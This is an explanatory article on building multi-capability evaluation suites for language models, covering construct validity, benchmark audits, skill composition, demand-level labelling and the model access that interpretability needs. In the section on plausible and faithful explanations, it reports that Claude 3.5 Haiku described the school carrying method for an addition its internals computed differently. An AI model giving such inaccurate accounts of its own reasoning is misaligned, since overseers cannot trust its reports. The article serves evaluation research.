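# Designing multi-capability evaluation suites for language models, with measures of interpretability

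## What a capability suite measures and what interpretability adds

An evaluation suite for a language model is a collection of tests that covers several abilities and runs under one set of rules, so people can read the results together. Developers use suites to check that a change in training has not damaged a model. Companies use them to choose between products, and safety researchers use them to look for dangerous abilities before a release. Most suites report how often a model answers correctly. Interpretability research instead studies what information a model holds and what computation leads to its answers. A suite can include both kinds of measurement if its evaluators have enough access to the model.

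### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a large mathematical function that works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are pieces ranging from one character to a whole word, and replaces each with a number. From this sequence, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", it may assign most of the probability to "Paris". Software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

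In symbols, the model gives $P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, the probability of each token given those before it. Multiplying these terms gives the probability of a whole answer. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 make an answer with probability 0.4. Open Evals, a team at the AI company Hugging Face, distinguishes two ways of scoring a model. In a generative evaluation, the model writes an answer and evaluators compare it with a reference. In a log-likelihood evaluation, evaluators instead attach each candidate answer to the question, add up the logarithms of its token probabilities, and usually adjust the sum for length. The candidate with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The two methods can give different results, because a model may rank the right option above three others but write something different when it isn't limited to those options.

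Some earlier models, of which Google's BERT is the best known, were trained to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Given "The capital of ___ is Paris", one of these masked models can use "Paris" to fill the gap. A model that continues text can use only "The capital of", and hundreds of places would fit. GPT models and today's chat models continue text, so a test item for them has to put everything the model needs before the answer.

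### Items, benchmarks and suites

An item is a single question or problem with its scoring rule. A benchmark is a set of items and a metric, such as the percentage correct, that together are meant to measure something. A capability is a general ability, such as arithmetic reasoning, that a model needs for many tasks. A suite is a group of benchmarks or item sets chosen to cover several capabilities and run under one protocol.

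Nobody can observe a capability directly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition from philosophy, under which a system is capable of something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The paper distinguishes this competence from performance, which is succeeding on a particular occasion. A model that refuses a question performs badly on it but may still have the competence to answer. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) adds that a success rate depends on the mix of test items, while a capability should not. For example, a model that solves 90% of easy mazes and 30% of hard ones scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 78% on a test with four easy mazes for every hard one. A test's construct validity is the extent to which its scores support claims about what it is said to measure.

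Suites have grown with the models. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English language-understanding tasks into one benchmark and added a hand-written diagnostic set. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that BERT soon dominated GLUE. Models built on BERT passed the human score in 2019, and SuperGLUE appeared that year with harder tasks. For BIG-bench, 442 researchers contributed 204 tasks intended to be too hard for the models of the day. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang and colleagues, 2022) presented HELM, whose designers began by listing what they would like to measure. Its 16 core scenarios and 7 categories of metric make 112 pairs, of which the team measured 98 and left the other 14 as visible gaps. By June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, was moving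 its Intelligence Index towards agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, version 5 gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. The general category includes a 3,000-item test, for which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* has separate components for accuracy and for hallucination, the making up of answers.

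### One wrong answer, three possible causes

The same wrong answer to a test item can come from different faults, each of which needs a different repair. Suppose an item reads, "Rosa saves 6 coins a day for a fortnight and then spends 24 of them. How many did she have before she spent any?" The right answer is 84, but a model answers 60. It may not have known how long a fortnight is and treated it as ten days. It may have made an arithmetic error, multiplying 6 by 10 and dropping the remaining 6 × 4. Or it may have misread the question and subtracted the 24 after correctly reaching 84.

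A benchmark made of such problems combines these failures into one percentage. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that scores are inferences, though evaluators treat them as measurements, and that every such inference assumes some theory of what the capability is. Their example is MMLU-Pro, a benchmark meant to test general understanding and reasoning, where one question may draw on factual recall, command of language and several forms of reasoning. A higher score doesn't show which of these improved.

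A model from educational testing, which Jo and Wilson set out, makes the difficulty exact. Each skill is either present or absent, and an item needs all of its skills together:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if every required skill is present} \\ g & \text{if any is absent} \end{cases}$$

Rosa's problem needs three skills, each of which can be present or absent, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations. Having all three gives a success rate of $1 - s$, where $s$ is the chance of a slip. The other seven combinations all give $g$, the chance of a lucky guess. Under this model, a thousand more problems with the same three requirements would not distinguish those seven. Items that need one skill each would distinguish them, such as asking how many days are in a fortnight, asking what 6 × 14 is, and giving a version of the story that states the total of 84 and asks for it back.

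The scheme's designers had people in mind and treated slips as random, which is a weakness when the test-taker is a language model. Jo and Wilson point out that a model's errors shift systematically with the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding text. A model could fail the question about Rosa's coins but pass the same sum about stamps, so one item per skill is too few.

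### What the model can do, what it knows, and why it gave this answer

Single-skill items narrow down the cause of a failure but don't establish it. A model may correctly answer that a fortnight is 14 days and still not use that number in Rosa's problem. Interpretability can help investigate the cause further, and it helps to consider three questions separately.

A model's capability is how often it succeeds on a given kind of item under stated conditions. Ordinary benchmarks measure this behaviour, and for many purposes, such as choosing a model to sort invoices, that is enough.

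What a model knows is harder to establish, because it can guess correctly without knowing a fact, or know the fact but answer wrongly because it misread the instruction. Evaluators can ask about the same fact in several ways, compare the probabilities of rival answers, or train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model answered without knowing the fact. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one group of components leads the model to decline a question by default, and signals associated with familiar names switch that group off. When the researchers activated those signals for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

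Correct answers need explaining as well as wrong ones, because a model can reach them in different ways. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could answer "Austin" because it had memorised that question, or because it combined the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. An accuracy score would count both as equally correct. Anthropic's researchers found an internal step that represented Texas, replaced it with California, and saw the answer change to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step on this prompt. Carro and colleagues say that understanding when and why models fail is often more important than ranking them by a single number.

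### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

The easiest way to find out why a model gave an answer is to ask it, and a chat model will nearly always supply a reason. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards for judging such a reason. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how well it matches what they consider the right reasons. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer.

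A model can give a plausible explanation of its answer that doesn't match how it computed it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path computed the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out its last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the 6 and the 9, write the 5 and carry the 1. That method is correct arithmetic, but it isn't what the researchers saw in the model. A faithful account of the two paths would probably seem stranger to most people.

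Anthropic acknowledges that even on short prompts the method used to produce the trace captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The trace is therefore stronger evidence that the two paths exist than that nothing resembling carrying happened elsewhere in the model. Researchers have to test any explanation indirectly, because they have no complete record of the model's reasoning to compare it with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because these tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

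Plausibility is still useful. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats it as a measure of how understandable and persuasive an explanation is, and a tutoring program needs explanations that pupils can follow. But evaluators go wrong when they take a high plausibility score as evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will act on it.

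### The access that each measure needs

Security researchers call access black-box when a tester can only send inputs and read outputs, white-box when the tester can inspect and alter everything inside the system, and grey-box when it falls in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies these terms to AI and lists the techniques each level permits. Four kinds of access matter for a capability suite.

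| Access | What evaluators can do | Measures it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text output | Send prompts and read replies | Accuracy of written answers; checks on whether the model followed instructions; human ratings of plausibility; tests with changed inputs |
| Token probabilities | See how probable the model makes each token | Log-likelihood scoring; finer measures of confidence; small shifts in an answer when the input changes |
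| Activations | Read the model's internal vectors and, with deeper access, change them | Probes; sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a few learned features; tests of circuits, the subsets of components that researchers think carry out a task |
| Gradients | Compute how much an output would change if an input or internal value changed slightly | Gradient-based estimates of which words or components mattered; fast searches for inputs that cause failures |

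The row for activations covers two levels of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places observing activations under grey-box access and changing them under white-box access. A probe requires only observation, while the Texas experiment required changing the activations.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all four kinds. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through the developer's interface or something similar, and they often get only the first row. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of most current third-party evaluations. Token probabilities have also become scarce. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra does not allow but the smaller GPT-6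 Luna does. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability field as always empty when developers call Claude through OpenAI's software. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. A reply said this was intended for the 3.x models.

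Outside evaluators who see only a closed model's written output cannot use log-likelihood scoring, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit tests or any other method that depends on internal access or gradients. They can still score written answers and rate explanations for plausibility. They can test explanations only against the model's behaviour, by changing an input and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. They can also estimate the probability of an answer by asking repeatedly, but a precise estimate takes many replies. If the true probability is 50%, a hundred independent replies give an estimate with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

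Developers have some reason for caution. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, but they think interfaces that run an evaluator's analysis on the developer's servers could reduce this risk. Until such interfaces are common, a suite that compares open and closed models has to separate the measures available for all the models from those available for only some.

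### Two models, 300 items

In an invented example that illustrates these distinctions, models A and B each answer the same 300 items, 100 for each of three capabilities.

| Capability | Items | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 100 | 80% | 70% |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 100 | 60% | 75% |
| Instruction following | 100 | 70% | 68% |
| All items | 300 | 70% | 71% |

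In the bottom row, the models differ by only three correct answers, 210 against 213, so they would look nearly equal on a leaderboard. The rows above show two rather different models. A leads by 10 points on recall, and B leads by 15 on arithmetic. The 2-point difference on instruction following may be due to chance.

Suppose the arithmetic items are word problems like Rosa's. Some of A's 40 wrong answers may come from a missing fact or a misread question, so they do not show that A is bad at arithmetic. A's better recall score makes missing facts a less likely explanation, but only if the recall items cover the kind of facts that the word problems use. B's 75 right answers do not show that B worked them out, because B may have seen some of the problems in training. The evaluators have the weights of both models, so they can examine the models' internals as well as count the answers.

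## Defining the capabilities the suite will test

Designers have to define each capability before they write any test items, because the definition determines which items belong in the set and which failures count against a model. For example, "arithmetic reasoning" could mean doing sums, setting up a word problem, or both, with or without a calculator, so scores of 60% and 75% for two models mean little without a definition.

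### From the intended use to a list of capabilities

Defining the capabilities starts with the decision the scores will inform. Suppose a company is choosing a model for software that checks ten-year-olds' homework, most of it arithmetic word problems. Its evaluators would first describe this use, including who will read the model's answers and the consequences of a mistake. They could then list the capabilities the software needs: arithmetic reasoning, reading a child's written working, recalling a few facts about units and dates, and following an instruction to give a hint instead of the answer.

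The evaluators then define each named capability by observable behaviour. An item writer can do little with "good at maths" but can write questions for "solves word problems that need one to three operations on whole numbers". If parts of a capability can fail separately, the evaluators list them and plan a score for each. They also write down what they have left out, which here might be geometry and fractions. A company that wants a model to check invoices could keep the name "arithmetic reasoning", but its definition would need to cover decimals, percentages and much larger numbers.

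Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that people read a word like "reasoning" as if it described a person, and so assume that related abilities come with it. Freiesleben proposes drawing a nomological network before writing any test, to map how a capability relates to narrower tasks and to neighbouring capabilities. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists use for human abilities, reasoning includes tasks such as continuing a sequence and solving a syllogism, and it has expected links to working memory and processing speed. Designers who start from whatever puzzles are available may leave out whole parts of the capability, a fault known as construct underrepresentation. The theory describes people, and Freiesleben accepts that the map for language models may differ.

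### Evidence that a test measures what its name says

Once evaluators have defined a capability, they can gather evidence of construct validity. Psychologists distinguish several kinds, including content validity, which is about whether a test covers the full construct or "only an easily measurable subset" (*Measurement Without Validity*, 2026). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark made of AIME questions contains few large, awkward numbers.

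Predictive validity is how well scores predict performance that matters outside the test. The homework company could test several models, then have teachers check their corrections to see whether the higher-scoring models make fewer mistakes. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) uses a check that is easier to arrange, estimating capabilities from some benchmarks and predicting scores on others held back from the analysis. This is useful evidence, though it doesn't show how well scores predict performance in a classroom.

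The remaining two kinds of validity depend on comparisons between tests. Convergent validity requires two tests of the same capability to rank models in much the same order, and discriminant validity requires tests of different capabilities to agree less. For example, the rankings from two sets of word problems should agree closely with each other and less closely with those from a test of politeness.

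Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as they agreed with one another. The team also tried to predict individual answers on pairs of benchmarks, giving each model first one ability per pair and then two. They scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second ability raised AUC by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, compared with 0.016 when both tested reasoning and 0.062 when one tested refusal of harmful requests and the other refusal of harmless ones.

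This does not establish that reasoning and knowledge are the same. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, and Kearns finds that capabilities extracted from benchmark scores often turn out to be proxies for model size. Desai and colleagues say their analysis does not remove such a general factor. Two capabilities can also be correlated across 53 models even when one model is strong in the first and weak in the second. But a designer who wants to report reasoning and knowledge in separate rows has to show that the rows give readers different information, and existing benchmarks offer little help with that.

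Individual benchmarks can also be mislabeled. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a passage in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

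The scoring format had an even broader effect. When Desai and colleagues predicted how closely two benchmarks agreed from shared concept and shared format together, format had the larger coefficient, 0.275 against 0.138. If a suite tests arithmetic by multiple choice and recall by free text that another model marks, part of the difference between their scores may come from the format. Using the same format for both would remove that explanation, and testing each capability in two formats would let evaluators measure the effect.

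A stricter theory of validity, which Freiesleben attributes to the psychologist Borsboom, requires that the capability really exists and that differences in it cause differences in scores. Interpretability research could in principle supply evidence for this, but Freiesleben notes that it has so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. In a joint suite, interpretability evidence is therefore more likely to support a claim about one well-defined part of arithmetic than one about reasoning in general.

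### What 445 benchmark papers did

Designers have few settled standards to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Bean and colleagues give the fullest picture of current practice. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, cut these to 2,189 with a keyword search, and used GPT-4o mini to screen them down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, they recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks and metrics, and what its designers claimed.

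The reviewers found an explicit definition of the target in 78.2% of the papers. They judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the term has several rival definitions or no clear one. They classed 61.2% of the targets as composite. Most designers with composite targets measured the parts separately (the reviewers recorded 261 "yes" answers and 46 "no" answers). Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark of something similar.

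Some of these percentages are softer than they look. Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 papers and gave the same answer 68.1% of the time on average. The team corrected for chance with the Brennan–Prediger kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $k$ the number of possible answers. The mean was 0.524, which is moderate. On whether a paper had defined its target, a yes-or-no question, reviewers agreed only 53.66% of the time, so kappa was 2 × 0.5366 − 1 = 0.073, barely better than tossing coins. The 78.2% should therefore be treated as a rough figure. It is also a little worrying in itself, since experts who had a paper in front of them often couldn't agree on whether it contained a definition. The figure for validity evidence rests on a question with a kappa of 0.305.

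The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences, some of which are widely used. But Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations don't depend on the exact percentages. Each comes with a checklist, and a designer can treat the recommendations as questions to answer before building anything. The right-hand column gives the answers for the invented homework checker.

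| Subject | Question for the designer | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What does the capability include and exclude, and which parts need their own scores? | Whole-number word problems, no geometry; separate scores for setting up and calculating |
| Other demands | What else must a model do to get an item right? | Read English and give a number in the requested form; test both separately |
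| Range | Do the items represent all the problems the definition covers? | Vary the operation, the size of the numbers and the number of steps |
| Reuse | What weaknesses come with items from an older test? | School papers favour round numbers, so write new items with awkward ones |
| Contamination | Could a model have seen the items in training? | Keep some items private |
| Comparison | Could chance explain the difference between two models? | Give an uncertainty range with each score |
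| Errors | Do wrong answers show a lack of this capability? | Sort a sample of errors by cause |
| Justification | Why should anyone accept the score as evidence? | Compare scores with teachers' checks of real homework |

Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every point. They suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each item skipped.

### Auditing the list against a taxonomy

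A designer can answer all eight questions well for each capability on the list and still have forgotten one. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, by Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), offers a taxonomy to check a list against. Its authors drew up 14 domains and 91 subskills from textbooks and research on human cognition, then rewrote the definitions so that they refer to a model's observable behaviour. They arranged the domains in three layers:

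- The primitive layer contains perception, attention and memory.
- The constructed layer contains reasoning, emotion, theory of mind (inferring what others know, believe or want), and two kinds of language competence. Semantic competence concerns what words and sentences mean, and pragmatic competence concerns what a speaker means in context.
- The integrative layer contains planning and decision-making, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), social reasoning, creativity, cultural competence and moral reasoning.

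To audit a suite, evaluators label each set of items with the domains and subskills it targets, then look for gaps and for sets that repeat each other. For the homework checker, word problems come under reasoning, and a child's written working comes mostly under semantic competence. Giving a good hint depends on working out what the child has misunderstood, which comes under theory of mind, and nothing on the company's list tests that. Cultural competence and moral reasoning also have no items, but the company may reasonably decide that it doesn't need them. Fang and colleagues recommend coverage that suits the intended use rather than equal coverage of all 14 domains.

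The subskills matter because a domain can look covered when only one part of it is. Fang and colleagues used language models to label 15,934 research papers. Of the papers that directly studied attention, 99.3% dealt with selecting relevant information and only 21.9% with sustaining attention. Six domains, including theory of mind and moral reasoning, were direct subjects of fewer than 2% of all the papers. These percentages describe what researchers studied, not how well models perform.

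The layers suggest where to look after a failure. If a model plans badly, its memory or reasoning may be at fault, and a follow-up test could check this. But Fang and colleagues present these links between layers as hypotheses that nobody has yet tested on language models. The taxonomy also has no domain for arithmetic, coding or following a required format, so it is more useful for checking a designer's list of capabilities than for replacing it.

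### Can a suite measure capabilities one at a time?

Separate rows are only a good guide to practical use if a model that has two capabilities can also use them together. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Law of the Weakest Link*, tested this with a benchmark called CrossEval. It covers seven single capabilities: English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use and long context, which means working with very long texts. It also covers seven pairs:

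- coding with reasoning
- image recognition with reasoning
- tool use with coding
- tool use with reasoning
- long context with coding
- Spanish with reasoning
- Spanish with image recognition

*Law of the Weakest Link* (2025) chose pairs of capabilities that were common in public records of real user queries, according to its conference version.

Each of the 14 categories has 100 prompts, 1,400 in all. GPT-4o rated the answers of 17 models from 1 to 5, guided by sample answers with human ratings, and the team converted the averages to a 100-point scale. They then looked at the 58 cases in which a model's scores on two individual capabilities differed by more than 3 points. In 38 of these, the model's score on the two combined was below both individual scores. In the other 20, it was between them but closer to the lower one. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, scored 56.81 on reasoning, 51.00 on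 image recognition and 49.88 on the two together.

Another experiment supports the idea that the weaker capability sets the limit. Zhong and colleagues gave Haiku extra instructions meant to improve its image recognition. Its image recognition score rose by 3.71 points and its reasoning score fell by 1.36, but the paired score rose by 4.58. Instructions meant to improve reasoning raised the reasoning score by 2.85 points but lowered the image recognition score by 0.99, and the paired score fell by 3.46.

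It is less clear that combining capabilities itself lowers performance. Where items are marked right or wrong, a paired score would usually fall below both single scores even without such an effect. If a model succeeds at one skill 80% of the time and at another 70% of the time, and the failures are independent, it will succeed at both on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of items. CrossEval's ratings aren't percentages correct, so this calculation does not apply to them directly, but the same reasoning makes the 38 cases less surprising.

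The paired prompts were also mostly different from the single ones, and may have been harder. The exceptions are the two pairs with Spanish, whose prompts the team translated from English ones. On Spanish with reasoning, the 17 models scored on average only about 1.6 points lower than on the English originals, and five of them scored slightly higher. On Spanish with image recognition, the average drop was about 0.6 points for the 12 models that took both versions. Across the whole benchmark, the average fell from 65.72 for single capabilities to 58.67 for pairs, and some of that larger gap probably comes from the choice of prompts.

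Later studies qualify the result. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that showing open models examples of two simple tasks could make them worse at a task that combined the two. *When Skills Fail to Compose*, published in November 2026, reports a much more severe failure under tightly controlled conditions. The researchers taught small models separate skills through soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before the input while the model itself stays fixed. For example, one skill shifts the digits of 26647378 to give 66473782, and another swaps neighbouring digits in that result to give 66747328. With both soft prompts in a single call, no model averaged more than 7.6% accuracy. When the output of the first skill was passed to a second call, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. The product rule cannot explain this loss, because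 nearly all the single skills were reliable.

Yet the same digit skills usually combined well with operations that appeared alongside them in training, with a median accuracy of 100%. With written instructions instead of soft prompts, the largest model came within 10 points of its two-call accuracy on 17 of 29 pairs in a separate set of record-editing tasks. *When Skills Fail to Compose* therefore shows that skills that are reliable separately can fail when combined, but not that they usually do so in ordinary use. The models tested in CrossEval all date from 2024 or earlier, so its scores don't show how often today's models fail in this way.

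A sensible new suite keeps the single-capability rows and adds combined items for the pairs of capabilities that its intended use requires. Evaluators can compare the combined score with the product of the single scores if all the scores are percentages correct on items of similar difficulty. If the combined score is well below the product, they can split the task into two calls to the model. A model that succeeds with two calls but fails with a single call has both skills but has trouble using them together.

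### A working definition of arithmetic reasoning

Arithmetic reasoning combines several skills. A definition for the homework checker might read: "Given a problem in plain English that supplies every fact needed, the model chooses the right operations on whole numbers up to 10,000 and calculates the result in one to three steps. It may write out its working but may not use a calculator." Under this definition, the two skills to score are setting up the problem and calculating. The definition excludes reading, factual recall and output format, although a model still needs at least some of them to answer.

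*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) separates the two parts by giving the same problem in four versions. This scheme works for the problem about Rosa's coins if "a fortnight" is changed to "14 days", so that solving it doesn't require recalling how long a fortnight is.

| Version | Item | Right answer | Part tested |
|---|---|---|---|
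| Full problem | Rosa saves 6 coins a day for 14 days and then spends 24. How many did she have before she spent any? | 84 | Both |
| Calculation | What is 6 × 14? | 84 | Calculating |
| Expression with numbers | The full problem, asking only for the expression | 6 × 14 | Setting up |
| Expression with letters | Rosa saves *x* coins a day for *y* days and then spends *z*. Write an expression for how many she had before she spent any. | *x* × *y* | Setting up, with no numbers to calculate |

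Three of the versions still require reading. A reading check on the same story, such as "How many coins did Rosa spend?", shows whether the model can pick out a stated detail, but not whether it understands how the details relate. The factual recall set tests whether the model knows the number of days in a fortnight. The scorer accepts "84", "84 coins" or "eighty-four", and the evaluators test whether the model follows a required format under instruction following.

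Letting a model write out its working can greatly change the result. Cheng and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on two sets of word problems. When the models had to answer immediately, they were much better at writing the expression than at calculating its value. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, letting four of the models write out their reasoning raised average accuracy by 62.8 percentage points on the full problems and 58.7 points on calculation, but only 6.7 points on writing expressions with letters. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the size of the gap may not carry over to newer ones. The study still shows that a low score on word problems can come almost entirely from errors in calculation.

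Some evidence from model internals also supports dividing the capability in this way. In Llama 3 8B, Cheng and colleagues found that information about which operation to use appeared in the middle layers, before the layers that calculated the answer. When they copied the activation for a subtraction into a problem that called for 5 + 3, the model's answer changed from 8 to 2. These were simple problems of one or two steps, so longer problems may work differently.

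Suppose model A takes the new items and again gets 60% of the full problems right. It also gets 97% of the calculations, 62% of the expressions with numbers and 98% of the reading checks right. Multiplying the rates for calculating and setting up gives 0.97 × 0.62, or about 60%, which matches its score on the full problems, so there is no sign of an extra loss from combining the two skills. Model A can do the calculations and find the details in the story, and most of its errors come from choosing the wrong operation or the wrong numbers.

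## Checking coverage by labelling what each item demands

After defining each capability, designers have to check that their items fit the definitions. A benchmark's name is little help, because it usually describes what the designers hoped to test. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with about 839,000 items in 10 languages. A language model labels every item by subject, by skill (knowledge, reasoning or values) and by whether it depends on a particular culture.

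One of the BenchHub researchers read each benchmark's abstract and documentation and listed the subjects its designers said it covered. A second researcher did the same and agreed on 91.7% of the benchmarks. According to the labels, 65.1% of the English items fell outside the listed subjects. For example, ToolBench, a test of how well models use software tools, includes questions that need knowledge of old basketball rosters. The labelling model got about 13% of subjects wrong on a validation set, which is too few to explain a mismatch of that size.

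### A grid of capabilities and levels

Subject labels don't show how hard the items are. To measure that, designers can rate how much of each capability an item requires, called its demand level, and count the items at each level. For example, the company with the homework checker might rate its 200 items from 0 (not needed) to 5+ on each capability.

| Capability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
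| Quantitative reasoning | 0 | 30 | 150 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Verbal comprehension | 0 | 120 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Modelling other minds | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each item counts once in every row. The bottom row shows the same gap as the audit in the previous section, since no item tests the skill that a good hint requires. The top row suggests that many items repeat the same test. If the 150 items at level 2 also make similar demands on reading, adding 50 more would reduce statistical error but reveal little else. The empty cells at levels 4 and 5+ are harmless for arithmetic, because ten-year-olds' homework doesn't reach those levels.

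Real benchmarks can be just as lopsided. *KLEAR* (2026) rates 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks on two four-level scales, one for the knowledge a question needs and one for how hard it is to apply that knowledge to the case described. One of the 16 possible combinations accounts for 39.6% of the questions, which need specialised professional knowledge but can be answered by recalling the right fact or rule. Only 0.1%, or about seven questions, combine everyday knowledge with the hardest level of application. A model could therefore do well on these benchmarks by recalling facts and rules, even if it has little skill in applying them.

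### How ADeLe labels an item

The most developed method of this kind is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). *Nature* published their later version under the same title in 2026. The team first wrote 18 rubrics, one for each scale.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
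| Knowledge (5) | Everyday; formal sciences; natural sciences; applied sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality; volume |

Each rubric describes the levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three example items for each level. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This item may be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

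The levels are meant to be absolute. At level $l$, a group of $10^l$ people should have more than a 95% chance of including at least one who answers correctly. If people succeed independently, that implies an individual success rate of about 3% at level 2. The labels don't seem to match this closely. Both the human raters and GPT-4o put a school problem about enlarging a picture in proportion at level 2 for formal knowledge, but far more than 3% of adults can probably solve it. Treating the levels as ordered steps is therefore safer than treating them as counts of people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes recalibrating the levels using human test results, adjusted to the world population with the help of a language model.

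Next, the team collected 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o apply all 18 rubrics to each one, which produced 289,944 labels. Five people also rated a sample. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on the $r_{WG}$ index, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good. They then settled on consensus ratings through discussion, and GPT-4o's agreement with these averaged 0.86.

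Six levels on 19 scales (the 18 above and a measure of guessing) give $6^{19}$ combinations, or about 600 trillion, so even 16,108 items cannot cover them all. Designers can realistically check each capability separately, along with the few combinations that their intended use requires. They can also cut repetition. The team removed about 62% of the items, mostly ones with near-duplicate demands, and the models' profiles stayed almost unchanged.

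### Reading a model's ability from the labels

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To find it for, say, knowledge of natural sciences, Zhou and colleagues group the items by their level on that scale. An item stays in the level-3 group only if none of its other demands is above 3, so that a failure is less likely to come from something else. They then plot the success rate for each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve:

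$$P(\text{success at level } d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d - a)}}$$

Here $a$ is the ability and $k$ sets how steeply the curve falls. When $d = a$, the exponent is zero, so the probability is ½. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 on natural sciences. If $k$ were 1, the model would solve about 79% of items at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

Llama answered 62% of the items in this analysis correctly. If evaluators added hundreds of copies of the level-5 items, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change. Calculating ability this way also requires only one model's answers, whereas item response theory uses many models' answers to estimate difficulty.

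Abilities above 5 are less certain. Items at level 5 and above all share one label, and the curve fit also includes an artificial point that assumes complete failure at level 20. That point has half the total weight in the fit, so a reported ability of 7 depends heavily on the assumption.

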